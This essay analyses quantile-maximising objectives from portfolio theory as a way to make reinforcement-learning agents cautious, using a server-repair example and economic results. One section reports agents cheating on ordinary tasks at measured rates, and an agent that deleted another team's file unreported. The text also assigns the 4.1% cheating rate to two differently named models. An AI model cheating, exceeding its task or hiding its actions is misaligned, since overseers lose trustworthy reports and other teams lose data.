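# Optimising a low quantile to make AI policies cautious: what portfolio results predict and what learned agents do

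## What it means to optimise a low quantile

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. A scoring rule returns a number, called the reward, after each action, and training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. A run is one pass through a task, and the agent's total reward is the sum of its rewards over a run. Because of chance, the same agent can get very different totals on two runs of the same task, so "more reward" can be defined in more than one way. The usual definition is a higher average total over many runs. Optimising a low quantile instead means raising a figure near the bottom of the range of totals, such as the 10th percentile, which about nine runs in ten reach or beat. Economists have worked out in some detail what investors with this goal would do. The hope is that an AI agent with the same goal will be cautious about actions whose outcomes vary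 widely.

For example, an agent that looks after a company's servers might find a fault one night. It can repair the fault itself or wake an engineer and ask. Asking is the safe action because its outcome is modest and nearly certain. Here it earns a fixed reward of 5. The repair usually earns more, but it sometimes makes things worse, and 2% of the time it destroys customer data. The numbers are invented, and the run consists of this one decision.

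| Chance | Reward from repairing | Chance of this reward or less | Reward from asking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | −100 | 2% | 5 |
| 2% | −5 | 4% | 5 |
| 8% | 6 | 12% | 5 |
| 10% | 7 | 22% | 5 |
| 18% | 8 | 40% | 5 |
| 20% | 10 | 60% | 5 |
| 16% | 12 | 76% | 5 |
| 12% | 13 | 88% | 5 |
| 8% | 15 | 96% | 5 |
| 4% | 20 | 100% | 5 |

Four ways of summing up these outcomes split evenly on what the agent should do.

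| Measure | Repair | Ask | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 8 | 5 | Repair |
| Variance (lower is better) | 253 | 0 | Ask |
| 10th percentile | 6 | 5 | Repair |
| Lower-tail mean, worst 10% | −17.4 | 5 | Ask |

The 10th percentile is the reward on the tenth-worst night in a hundred. The lower-tail mean, called conditional value at risk (CVaR) in finance, is the average reward over the ten worst nights, which here are two at −100, two at −5 and six at 6. Unlike the percentile, it therefore depends on how bad the worst nights are.

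On an unfamiliar server, where ordinary repairs turn out less predictably, the reward of 6 might become 2 and the reward of 20 might become 28. The mean would still be 8, so an agent that maximises the mean would carry on repairing. The 10th percentile would drop to 2, so an agent that maximises it would ask for help. This caution on unfamiliar servers is what makes the objective attractive. But if the penalty for data loss in the first table were 10,000 instead of 100, the 10th percentile would still be 6, because the loss happens on fewer than one night in ten.

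### The quantile and its level

Write X for the total reward and F(x) for the chance that X comes out at x or less. For a level τ between 0 and 1, the τ-quantile is

Q_τ[X] = inf{x : F(x) ≥ τ},

the smallest reward at which the accumulated chance reaches τ. The 10th percentile is the case τ = 0.1. In the table the accumulated chance is 4% at a reward of −5 and 12% at a reward of 6. No reward sits at exactly 10%, so the definition picks the first one past it, which is 6. A decision maker has τ-quantile preferences, in the sense of de Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022), in *Portfolio Selection in Quantile Decision Models*, if it ranks one gamble above another whenever the first has the higher τ-quantile.

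Economists normally explain caution by the curve of a utility function. If each extra unit of money is worth a little less than the one before, a gamble is worth less than its average, and the more the function bends the more cautious the investor. None of this carries over. Apply any continuous, strictly increasing function ψ to the outcomes and the quantile goes along with it, Q_τ[ψ(X)] = ψ(Q_τ[X]), because the function leaves the outcomes in the same order and the same night is still the tenth-worst. The bend in the utility function therefore drops out. For someone who designs rewards this has an awkward side: a heavier penalty on outcomes already at the bottom of the list makes a mean-maximising agent more careful and leaves a quantile-maximising one as it was. (The result concerns a transformation of the whole total. In a model where rewards arrive over time, de Castro, Galvao and Nunes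 (2025), in *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences*, find that the utility function matters again, though only for how the agent trades the present against the future.)

That leaves only τ to determine the attitude to risk. De Castro and colleagues state in Proposition 2.2 that, of two decision makers, the one with the lower τ is more averse to uncertainty. This means that whenever the other would take a sure amount q over a gamble X, the more averse one would too. One direction is easy to check. Every quantile of a sure amount q is q itself. If q is at least as large as the gamble's 10th percentile, it is also at least as large as its 5th percentile, because a lower percentile is never larger than a higher one. So whoever maximises the 5th percentile accepts every safe option that a 10th-percentile maximiser accepts, and possibly some more.

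The economist Charles Manski gives a more general version in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1986). He counts one action as riskier than another if their cumulative probability curves cross once, with the riskier action more likely to end badly below the crossing and more likely to end well above it. Agents with τ below the probability at which the curves cross choose the safer action, and agents with τ above it choose the riskier one. For the server agent that probability is 4%, so it asks when τ is 0.04 or lower and repairs when τ is higher. In this choice, the agent's caution therefore changes all at once rather than gradually as τ falls. Investors who can divide their money between a risky asset and a risk-free one show a similar all-or-nothing pattern.

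The extreme values of τ correspond to two older rules. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, points out that τ = 0 gives maxmin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case, and τ = 1 gives maxmax, the rule of choosing the action with the best possible outcome. Maxmin is hard to follow in practice, since a person who followed it would never drive, for example. A low but positive τ is a way to be cautious without basing the choice entirely on the worst case.

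"Risk-averse" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use, though. Rostek advises against the rule in problems where the spread of outcomes is itself a concern. I think this limits the hope of using the rule to make AI policies cautious, but doesn't rule it out. A low-quantile agent responds to spread only where the spread moves the quantile, as it did on the unfamiliar server. Raising the top reward from 20 to 200 greatly increases the variance but doesn't change the agent's choice, and most operators would be happy with that. They would be less happy that the agent also ignores changes to the lowest rewards when those changes don't move the quantile. Manski had already called the model's indifference classes too large. Two actions can share a 10th percentile while one of them is better everywhere else, and the rule doesn't favour the better one. He proposes breaking such ties with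 a second quantile, then a third.

A hazard that the agent cannot affect can also change its choice, which matters to anyone who tests such an agent. Suppose that on 8% of nights a power cut reduces the reward to zero whatever the agent does. The chance that a night with a repair ends at zero or worse is now about 11.7%, so the 10th percentile of repairing falls from 6 to 0. The 10th percentile of asking is still 5, so the agent switches from repairing to asking. An agent that maximises expected utility would never do this, because the power cut replaces the same share of nights under both options. Such an agent obeys the independence axiom, which says that mixing the same third gamble into two options should not change which is better. Baruník, Sárkány and Janásek (2026), in *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution*, prove that quantile preferences violate this axiom at every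 τ, and hence that no utility function, however steeply curved, reproduces them in general. One can defend the switch on the grounds that the power cuts have used up most of the room for bad nights, but it means that a measured level of caution depends on both the agent and its surroundings.

### Safety first

The idea predates its name and appears in A. D. Roy's article "Safety First and the Holding of Assets" (*Econometrica*, Volume 20, Issue 3, 1952). Roy's investor sets a disaster level, or floor, for wealth and chooses the portfolio with the smallest chance of ending below it. The rule covers a single period. As *Risks and Rewards Minimizing Shortfall Probability* recounts, Roy made it workable with Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the mean and the variance. For any floor d below the mean, the chance of ending at or below d is at most the variance divided by (mean − d)². How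 close this cap is to the true chance depends on the floor. For the server repair, a floor of −100 gives a cap of 2.2%, against a true chance of 2%, while a floor of 0 gives a cap well above 100%, which is uninformative.

Kataoka turned the rule round in 1963: fix the chance of a shortfall that the investor will tolerate, and push the floor as high as it will go. That is the low-quantile objective, and the link between the two versions follows from the definition of the quantile. If the chance of ending at t or lower is at least τ, then t is among the values from which the definition takes the smallest, so the quantile is at most t. And if the quantile is at most t, the accumulated chance has already reached τ by the time it gets to t, since it never decreases. The two statements are therefore equivalent, and so are their opposites:

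F(t) < τ exactly when Q_τ[X] > t.

Keeping the chance of ending at or below a floor under 10% is equivalent to keeping the 10th percentile above that floor. Manski states the relation in this form. Baruník and colleagues instead equate a chance of at most τ with a τ-quantile of at least the floor, and for that they assume that outcomes vary continuously. This assumption can matter for AI agents, whose outcomes are often discrete (the tests pass or they fail). In the table, the 10th percentile is 6, so it meets a floor of 6, but the chance of ending at or below 6 is 12%.

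Although the two constraints are equivalent, the two rules can choose different actions. If the server agent's floor is zero, repairing ends at or below it 4% of the time and asking never does, so both actions keep that chance under 10% and both have a 10th percentile above zero. Under Roy's rule the agent asks, because that minimises the chance of disaster. Under the quantile rule it repairs, because that gives the higher 10th percentile. An operator who knows which outcome counts as a disaster has a reason to prefer Roy's rule, while one who knows only what failure rate is tolerable will find the quantile rule easier to specify. Finance mostly uses neither rule. Its standard risk measure, "value at risk", is a quantile of losses, but Rostek notes that practitioners typically set a limit on it and maximise the mean within that limit.

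Manski turned quantiles into a theory of preference by asking whether a rational rule could depend only on the order of outcomes and not on how far apart they lie. He found two such rules. The first maximises a quantile, and he believed it was new. The second maximises the chance of beating a fixed level, which generalises Roy's rule. Two later papers supplied axioms. Chambers (2009), in *An Axiomatization of Quantiles on the Domain of Distribution Functions*, characterises quantiles by three conditions: relabelling outcomes without changing their order makes no substantive difference, a distribution that is better throughout never ranks lower, and a technical continuity condition holds. Rostek starts from a person's choices and shows that, if they satisfy five conditions, an observer can infer the person's τ and, except when τ is at either extreme, the probabilities the person has in mind.

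This literature describes a coherent way of choosing but does not recommend one for machines. De Castro and colleagues say they do not prescribe quantile maximisation for every problem, and they cite experiments in which it describes between 30 and 50% of participants better than expected utility does. Engineers adopted quantiles for more practical reasons. Gilbert, Weng and Xu, who study quantile objectives for sequential decisions, mention that Amazon tunes its cloud services to the 99.9th percentile. A service company wants nearly all of its customers satisfied, and an average can hide the ones who are not.

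### From a preference to a trained policy

A textbook investor knows the probability of each outcome, but a learned agent must learn from the runs it has tried. Training uses those runs to produce a policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. The server agent's policy takes logs and error messages as input and outputs "repair" or "ask".

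Many training methods use two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy, which chooses the actions. The critic estimates the value of a state, meaning how well a run is likely to go from there. Training shifts the actor towards actions that lead to higher estimates from the critic. The value is ordinarily the expected total reward. To optimise a low quantile, the critic has to estimate that quantile instead, so it must learn something about the shape of the distribution of total reward. Distributional reinforcement learning methods do this by learning the spread of total reward as well as its mean.

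A network can learn a quantile from samples because, as Manski mentions in passing, the τ-quantile is the forecast that minimises a particular expected penalty. The penalty is proportional to the size of the error, with forecasts that are too high and too low weighted in the ratio (1 − τ) to τ. At τ = 0.1, a forecast that is one unit too high is penalised nine times as heavily as one that is one unit too low, so the best forecast is the 10th percentile. A critic trained to reduce this penalty can approach the 10th percentile without being given the chances in the table, but it needs enough bad runs to learn from, and these are scarce by definition.

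Baruník and colleagues have trained portfolio policies this way at low, middle and high values of τ, so the theory can now be compared with a learned agent, at least for investing. Anyone who must build or approve a cautious AI policy needs to know whether the same objective produces caution where it is wanted. The operator of the server agent wants it to ask when a repair could have many different outcomes and otherwise to proceed. The operator also wants it to avoid the repair that destroys customer data on two nights in a hundred, but the agent chooses that repair at τ = 0.1.

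## What portfolio theory predicts a low-quantile agent will do

The server agent can only repair or ask, but an investor can divide money in any proportion between a risky asset and a safe one. In the simplest model, an investor who maximises a low quantile still holds only the risky asset up to a certain level of volatility and only the safe one beyond it, rather than moving money out of the risky asset gradually as one might expect of a cautious investor.

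### One risky asset and one safe asset

Suppose the investor has wealth W and puts a share α of it into the risky asset for one period. Each unit of money in the risky asset becomes R units, where R is random, and each unit in the risk-free asset becomes a known amount R_f. An R_f of 1.04 is a gain of 4%. Wealth at the end is

W[αR + (1 − α)R_f].

Final wealth never falls as R rises, so its τ-quantile comes from putting the τ-quantile of R into the same formula:

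W[αQ_τ[R] + (1 − α)R_f].

As the risky share α goes from 0 to 1, the τ-quantile of final wealth moves in a straight line from W·R_f to W·Q_τ[R], so it is highest at one end or the other. De Castro and colleagues state that the investor therefore holds only the risky asset if its τ-quantile return exceeds the safe return, holds only the safe asset if it is lower, and is indifferent between all mixtures if the two are equal. The share stays between 0 and 1 only because their model rules out short selling and borrowing.

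In *Tailoring Portfolio Choice via Quantile-Targeted Policies*, an earlier version of their portfolio paper, Baruník, Janásek and Sárkány (2025) reach the same rule and illustrate it with a safe return of 1.04 and a normally distributed risky return with a mean of 1.10. The 10th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.2816 standard deviations below its mean. At τ = 0.1, the investor therefore switches from the risky asset to the safe one when the risky return's standard deviation rises above (1.10 − 1.04)/1.2816 = 0.0468.

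The mean-variance investor, the usual model of a cautious investor, behaves differently. This investor maximises the mean return minus γ/2 times the variance, where γ measures dislike of risk. The best share to hold in the risky asset is then (μ − r)/(γσ²), where μ is the mean risky return, σ is its standard deviation and r is the safe return. The table uses γ = 66.7, which makes this investor hold 100% in the risky asset at a standard deviation of 0.03.

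| Standard deviation | 10th percentile of R | Share at τ = 0.1 | Mean-variance share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.030 | 1.062 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.046 | 1.041 | 100% | 43% |
| 0.048 | 1.038 | 0% | 39% |
| 0.051 | 1.035 | 0% | 35% |

The mean-variance investor sells more than half the risky asset before the low-quantile investor sells any, but still holds a third of it after the low-quantile investor has sold all of it.

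Setting a floor under a quantile is the same as limiting the chance of a shortfall, so the rule means that the investor takes the risk only if the chance of doing no better than the safe asset is under τ. That chance is 2.3% when the standard deviation is 0.03 and 12% when it is 0.051.

The investor's choice depends on the mean and shape of the return distribution as well as its volatility. In another example from Baruník and colleagues, the risky asset gains 30% on average with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The investor at τ = 0.1 puts everything into it, because its 10th percentile is a gain of 4.4% and the safe asset pays 4%. They also show how to build an asset that has the same mean and variance as a normally distributed one but a worse lower tail. For instance, an asset with a mean gain of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points could gain 1.9% with a probability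 of 12% and 11.1% otherwise. The investor at τ = 0.1 would put everything into the normally distributed asset with that mean and standard deviation but nothing into this one, while the mean-variance investor would treat the two assets the same.

People don't behave quite like this. De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022), in *Experiments on portfolio selection*, had 71 students divide 100 tokens between two payoffs in each of 90 tasks. In 21 of the tasks, one payoff was fixed. When offered a fixed $2 or a random amount between $0 and $20, most students put no more than a quarter of their tokens on the $2, which is roughly what the quantile rule predicts for anyone with τ above 0.1. As the fixed payoff rose, they gradually put more on it. The average student's estimated τ was 0.32, and a strict quantile maximiser with that τ would put nothing on the fixed payoff until it reached $6.40, and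 everything on it from then on. The mean-variance model fitted more of these 21 tasks than the quantile model did. A trained agent may not behave like these students, but an operator who imagines how a careful colleague would respond to rising risk will probably expect a gradual retreat, which the objective doesn't produce here.

### When conditions may improve

Adding more periods does not by itself lead the investor to mix the risky and safe assets. Baruník and colleagues apply the quantile step by step. They work backwards from the end, at each step taking the τ-quantile of the current reward plus the value of the next state. If the risky return is independent from one period to the next, their investor compares its quantile with the safe return in each period and puts either everything or nothing in the risky asset.

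The result changes when volatility persists from one period to the next. In a two-period example, the market is either calm, with a standard deviation of 0.03, or volatile, and has a 0.7 chance of staying in its current state in the next period. The investor cares only about final wealth. In the second period the one-period rule applies, so an investor with τ = 0.1 puts everything into the risky asset if the market is calm and nothing if it is volatile. In the first period, the same investor puts 46% into the risky asset when the market is volatile.

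To see why, suppose the standard deviation in the volatile regime is 0.051, and start with an investor who holds nothing risky in the first period. The investor's money grows by a factor of 1.04 in that period. If the market is still volatile in the second period, it grows by 1.04 again, for a total growth factor of 1.0816. If the market has calmed, the investor values the second period at the 10th percentile of the calm return, 1.0616, for a total of 1.1040. The 10th percentile over both branches is 1.0816, since the volatile branch has 70% of the probability.

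If the investor now adds a little of the risky asset, final wealth varies slightly within each branch, but the calm branch still lies almost entirely above the volatile one. The worst 10 cases in 100 therefore all come from the 70 in which the market stays volatile, and they make up the worst 14.3% of those. In effect, the investor now judges the risky return by its 14.3rd percentile (1.0455), which is above the safe return, instead of its 10th (1.0346), which is below it. A small risky holding therefore raises the overall 10th percentile. The risky asset does no better than the safe one 12% of the time, but this coincides with the market staying volatile only 0.7 × 12% = 8.4% of the time, which is under the 10% limit.

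A larger holding also widens the range of outcomes in the calm branch. Once that branch's bad outcomes begin to fall among the worst 10%, the advantage shrinks. The table lists the 10th percentile of final wealth per unit of starting wealth.

| Risky share in the first period | 0.7 chance that volatility persists | 0.9 chance that volatility persists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0816 | 1.0816 |
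| 20% | 1.0827 | 1.0811 |
| 40% | 1.0832 | 1.0805 |
| 60% | 1.0829 | 1.0797 |
| 80% | 1.0823 | 1.0787 |
| 100% | 1.0814 | 1.0777 |

If volatility persists with a chance of 0.9, the worst 10 cases in 100 all fall among the 90 in which it persists. The 10% quantile is therefore the 11.1th percentile of the risky return in those 90 cases. That is 1.0377, which is below the safe return, so the best share goes back to zero. This happens once the chance of persistence rises above about 0.835.

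The best share is very sensitive to the standard deviation. It is nearly 90% at a standard deviation of 0.048, about 48% at 0.050, about 40% at 0.051, and zero above about 0.056. The published 46% corresponds to a value just above 0.050. If the standard deviation rose from 0.048 to 0.051, a mean-variance investor would cut the holding by about a ninth, while the low-quantile investor would cut it by more than half. Baruník and colleagues present their results as a foundation for volatility scaling, the practice of cutting exposure in proportion to recently measured volatility. Their example supports cutting exposure when volatility is high, but by much more than the usual formula prescribes. Getting the share right also gains very little, since the best choice in the table raises the 10th percentile by only 0.15%. A learning algorithm would need a very large number of samples to tell 40%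 from 60%.

I also question their account of why the investor stays in. They write that a small position helps "by keeping access to better future regimes". But in the example, the market calms down with the same probability whatever the investor holds, and an investor who is out in the first period can still buy in fully in the second, so staying in does not preserve any access. The prospect of calm matters because it puts 30% of the probability on good outcomes, so a larger share of the remaining outcomes can be bad before the 10th percentile is bad too. An investor with a power utility function, a standard choice in economics, would hold the same first-period share with or without the prospect of calm, because the later growth is independent of the first-period return and multiplies all its outcomes alike.

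For the server agent, this is the reverse of the power cut. The agent asks on the unfamiliar server because a repair has a 12% chance of earning no more than the 5 it gets for asking. If the run ends with a bonus of 20 on 30% of nights, whatever the agent has done, the chance that a night with a repair ends at 5 or less falls to 9%, so the agent repairs. The repair is as risky as before, and the customer whose data are at risk gets no share of the bonus. An operator who tests such an agent during a bad spell that looks permanent may therefore find it more careful than it will be in one that looks likely to pass.

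### Two risky assets

When neither asset is safe, a low-quantile investor usually does spread the money. If two independent assets are each equally likely to pay anything between 0 and 1, the 10th percentile of either one is 0.1. An investor who puts half in each gets a very bad result only when both do badly. The chance that the average of the two is at or below q is 2q² for q up to 0.5, and this reaches 10% at q = 0.224, so splitting the money more than doubles the 10th percentile. It also lowers the 90th percentile from 0.9 to 0.776, because a very good result now requires both assets to do well. The best policy is to split equally for any τ up to 0.5 and to hold a single asset above that.

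De Castro and colleagues prove a general version in their theoretical paper. If two assets have the same worst case and τ is low enough, the best portfolio always contains both, even when one asset looks plainly inferior. For example, if one asset pays between 0 and 2 and the other between 0 and 1, the investor puts half the money into the second for any τ up to 0.25. At high τ, under somewhat stronger conditions, the best portfolio contains only one asset. If the assets differ, it is the one with more upside.

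The result depends on the assets having similar worst cases. If one asset pays between 0.5 and 1 and the other between 0 and 1, the investor holds only the first at every τ, since any money in the second allows outcomes worse than the first can produce. There is also a pair for which the investor holds only one asset at low τ, both at intermediate τ, and only one again at high τ. Lowering τ can therefore make a portfolio less diversified.

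Lowering τ can also leave the portfolio unchanged. For two independent normal assets with the same mean and variances of 1 and 2, every investor with τ up to 0.5 puts two thirds in the less volatile asset. The τ above which investors stop diversifying depends on the payoff distributions. In simulations, it is 0.5 for two identical normal assets, about 0.8 for two identical assets with a strong skew towards high payoffs, and about 0.3 for two normal assets with different means.

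The authors then apply the model to monthly returns from 1980 to 2016 on one-month US Treasury bills, an index of US government bonds and the S&P 500 share index. Bills earned 0.36% a month on average, bonds 0.61% and shares 0.68%, with standard deviations of 0.30, 1.58 and 3.64 percentage points. When the investor can choose only between bills and one of the other two, the result is close to all-or-nothing. If returns were normal and bills perfectly safe, the investor would move into bonds at a τ of about 0.44 and into shares at about 0.47, so an investor anywhere near τ = 0.1 would not touch either. (Monthly decisions make this worse, since over short periods the spread of returns is large compared with their average.)

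With bills, bonds and shares all available, the investor holds only bills at very low τ and only shares at high τ. In between, the portfolio changes gradually, starting from mostly bills with small, equal amounts of bonds and shares. The mixtures that contain bills probably arise because the bill rate varied over those 37 years, so bills weren't quite risk-free in the data. Most of the change in behaviour happens at τ between 0.4 and 0.6, a range that the paper matches to a wide span of mean-variance investors, from bold to fairly cautious. A designer who adjusted τ below 0.4 would see little change in behaviour.

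### From a safe asset to a safe action

For an agent that chooses once, a safe action such as asking corresponds to the risk-free asset, and the one-period rule applies unchanged. The agent repairs only if the probability that a repair earns no more than asking is below τ. At τ = 0.1, this condition holds on the familiar server but not on the unfamiliar one. A repair can't be divided, but this doesn't affect the result, because an investor who could divide the stake would still put all of it in either the risky or the risk-free asset.

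Unlike an investor, who takes the safe return from the market, the designer of an agent chooses the reward for asking. This reward is a second control over caution, and the designer can easily set it by accident. With τ held at 0.1, a reward of 6.5 for asking would make the agent ask about familiar servers too, and a reward of 1 would make it repair unfamiliar ones. τ alone is therefore little help in predicting how cautious an agent will be without the reward for the safe action.

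Some agents can vary their exposure. Suppose the server agent can install a patch on any number of a hundred machines, and the patch will either work on all of them or fail on all of them. This is the case of one risky asset, so the agent installs the patch on every machine or on none. Engineers would normally try it on a few machines first. An agent that plans over several steps might do the same to learn whether the patch works, but an agent with the one-step objective has no reason to.

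Suppose instead that a hundred unfamiliar servers have separate faults, so the repairs succeed or fail independently, and that the objective is the 10th percentile of the average reward across all of them. Because the risk is diversified, that percentile is about 5.8 if the agent repairs every server, compared with 5 if it always asks. An agent that would ask about any one server alone therefore repairs them all and, on average, destroys the data on two. An investor's gains offset their losses because both go into the same account, but the successful repairs do not compensate the customers who lost their data.

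Choosing between two actions at random differs from holding a share of each. An investor with half the money in each of two assets receives the average of their payoffs every time, while an agent that tosses a coin receives the full payoff of one action or the other. The agent's outcomes follow a mixture of the two distributions. A quantile of a mixture always lies between the same quantiles of its parts, so randomising can match the better action but never beat it. On the unfamiliar server, an agent that repairs with probability p ends at 2 or less with a chance of 0.12p. As long as p is below five sixths, that chance stays under 10% and the 10th percentile stays at 5, the same as for always asking. An agent that repairs on four nights in five therefore scores as well, judged from the start of the night, as one that never repairs. If repairing with probability 0.5 averaged the payoffs, the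 10th percentile would fall to 3.5 and the objective would reflect the extra risk. The portfolio policies of Baruník and colleagues also draw their weights at random, but each draw is a set of shares, so their agent can mix in both ways.

The comparison is weakest where no action is safe. If the engineer fails to answer on 12% of nights and the fault then brings the server down, the 10th percentile of the reward for asking is the reward for a crashed server. The agent may then prefer the repair even on the unfamiliar machine, perhaps rightly. Both options are now risky, and a low τ does not generally favour the one that involves a human.

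Stopping can also be the harmful option. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a database, and stopping would leave the data unreadable, for a certain reward of −40, while carrying on has a 10th-percentile reward of −30. An agent that maximises the 10th percentile carries on, but a lower τ might make it stop and do the damage for sure. Investors rarely face this problem because they can sell. Trading costs in the experiments of Baruník and colleagues are between 0.01% and 0.2%, so selling a risky position there is always cheap. If stopping becomes harmful once an agent has begun, caution has to affect the decision to begin, and the reward for that first step must already reflect the harm of stopping later.

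## Setting the quantile level against the probability of failure

A designer can set the right penalty for every harm and still get a reckless agent, because a low-quantile agent responds to the size of a penalty only if the harm is likely enough. Suppose a failure is worse than every other outcome and happens with probability p, which is below τ. The τ-quantile of the total reward is then a quantile of the runs without a failure, at the slightly lower level

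(τ − p)/(1 − p).

This formula does not include the severity of the failure. For the server agent, p is 2% and τ is 10%, so the agent in effect maximises the 8.2th percentile of its reward on nights without data loss. If the added probability came from the better outcomes, the chance of data loss could rise from 2% to just under 8% and the 10th percentile would stay at 6. The 10th percentile would drop to −5 if the chance of data loss reached 8%, and to −100 if it reached 10%.

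### A crash that the quantile misses

Baruník and colleagues built a two-outcome asset with the same mean and variance as a normally distributed one. It can show how much a low quantile can miss. Their recipe works for any crash probability p. The asset pays μ − σ√((1 − p)/p) with probability p and μ + σ√(p/(1 − p)) otherwise, which gives a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. Their proof that a low-quantile investor can prefer the normal asset covers only τ up to p. Just above p, the investor prefers the crash-prone asset.

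With p = 0.1, the asset ends three standard deviations below its mean one time in ten, and a third of a standard deviation above it otherwise.

| τ | Quantile of the crash-prone asset | Quantile of the normal asset | Investor's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | μ − 3σ | μ − 3.09σ | Crash-prone |
| 0.05 | μ − 3σ | μ − 1.64σ | Normal |
| 0.1 | μ − 3σ | μ − 1.28σ | Normal |
| 0.2 | μ + 0.33σ | μ − 0.84σ | Crash-prone |
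| 0.5 | μ + 0.33σ | μ | Crash-prone |
| 0.7 | μ + 0.33σ | μ + 0.52σ | Normal |

At τ = 0.2, which most people would call a cautious setting, the investor prefers the crash-prone asset by more than a standard deviation. The preferred asset also changes three times as τ rises. Manski's result that a lower τ favours the safer action assumes that the two cumulative probability curves cross once, but here they cross three times.

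If the mean and variance stay fixed, a rarer crash must be larger, and one with a probability of 1% is a fall of about ten standard deviations. An investor who maximises the 5th percentile (τ = 0.05) still prefers the crash-prone asset to the normally distributed one, because the crash-prone asset's 5th percentile is slightly above its mean.

Setting τ equal to an estimated failure probability is also unwise. If the crash probability falls from 10% to 9.9%, the 10th percentile jumps by 3.3 standard deviations. At exactly 10%, the quantile is by definition the crash outcome, but the loss used to train a critic to forecast the quantile is the same for every forecast between the two outcomes, so a trained critic could settle anywhere in that range.

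### Runs that pass or fail

Many tasks for AI agents have only two outcomes that matter, pass and failure. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the τ-quantile is 1 when the failure rate is below τ and 0 otherwise. At τ = 5%, agents that fail 0.1% and 4.9% of the time both score 1, while agents that fail 6% and 60% of the time both score 0. A developer optimising this quantile therefore has no incentive to reduce an agent's failure rate unless the reduction takes it from above the threshold to below it.

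Failure rates of current agents fall on both sides of such a threshold. The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and one of its tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 4.1%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The test does not involve quantile training, but if a developer scored each honest run 1 and each run with cheating 0, the 5th percentile would be 1 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 and 0 for Gemini 4 Neon. It would not distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from Claude Fable 5.2, although Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about five times as often.

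It also wouldn't reflect how much damage the cheating did. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. A run like that would count the same as one in which the agent harmlessly exploited a scoring flaw.

A developer may not know which side of the threshold an agent is on. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%), so its true rate could easily be above 5%. Tests can also miss failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in an agent's reasoning and actions, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a test caught only four out of five cheating runs, a measured rate of 4.1% would mean a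 true rate of 5.1%.

The quantile also depends on the choice of tasks. An agent that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would cheat 4% of the time on average, so its 5th percentile over the whole set would be 1. A customer who needed only that one kind of task would get a dishonest result every time.

### Investors who can choose where to lose

An investor who can only divide money between a risky asset and a safe one has little control over when losses occur. Options and other contracts let an investor choose how much to end up with in each state of the market. This makes low-quantile objectives and limits more dangerous, because the investor can move losses into outcomes below the quantile, where their size doesn't count.

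In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), Basak and Shapiro studied managers who maximise expected utility under a value-at-risk limit, which caps the chance of ending below some floor at a level α. Their managers dislike risk, trade continuously, and can buy any pattern of payoffs at a known price. The invented example below applies the same logic to a single period. A manager with 100 to invest and logarithmic utility faces three possible states of the market. The fourth column shows the manager's final wealth with no limit, and the fifth shows it when the chance of ending below 90 may not exceed 5%. The last column shows the final wealth of an investor who maximises only the 10th percentile of final wealth.

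| Market | Chance | Price today of 1 paid in this state | No limit | With the limit | Highest 10th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 80% | 0.64 | 125.0 | 115.3 | 113.6 |
| Poor | 15% | 0.24 | 62.5 | 90.0 | 113.6 |
| Worst | 5% | 0.12 | 41.7 | 38.4 | 0 |

To meet the limit, the manager has to raise wealth in the poor market from 62.5 to 90. The money comes from the other two markets, so wealth in the worst market falls from 41.7 to 38.4. The limit makes losses less frequent but makes the worst loss larger.

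Basak and Shapiro prove this in their more general setting. The manager insures against moderately bad states and leaves the worst ones, whose total probability is exactly α, uninsured. The uninsured states are the most expensive to insure, because money is worth most when everyone is short of it, and they are the same whatever the manager's tastes or wealth. When a large loss occurs, it is larger than it would have been without the limit. Basak and Shapiro propose limiting the expected loss instead of the probability of loss, and they show that losses are then smaller than with no limit. For reasonable parameter values, expected losses can be several times as large under the value-at-risk limit as under the expected-loss limit.

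An operator who tells an agent to maximise its average reward while failing on less than 5% of runs sets the same kind of limit. If the agent has limited time for checks, it will do best by using that time on the failures that are quickest to prevent, which need not be the most harmful. The comparison holds only as far as the agent can trade one failure for another. An investor can make such trades at market prices, while the server agent could make them only through its own actions, for example by skipping a backup to make time to test a repair. More capable agents will probably find more of these trades.

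The investor in the last column has no utility function to limit the risk they take. Money above the 10th percentile does not improve the objective, and neither does money in the states below it. The best plan is therefore to buy the same payoff in the cheapest states until the chance of missing it is just under τ, and to buy nothing in the rest. The good and poor markets together cost 0.88 per unit, so 100 buys a payoff of 113.6 in both and nothing in the worst market. Holding only the safe asset would give 100 in every market. A low-quantile investor who would avoid an ordinary risky asset may accept a 5% chance of losing everything to gain 13.6% otherwise.

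Economists call this a goal-reaching problem, and de Castro and colleagues cite studies of it by Kulldorff (1993) and by Föllmer and Leukert (1999). *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (He, Jiang and Kou, 2020) gives a related result for an investor who trades continuously in a market where interest rates, average returns and volatilities change only in ways known in advance. If this investor commits at the start to the plan with the highest median final wealth, the risky holdings can become arbitrarily large, and final wealth has a ceiling. But an investor who knows they will reconsider at every moment takes no risk for any τ below 0.5, at least among plans in which the amount at risk is a linear function of wealth.

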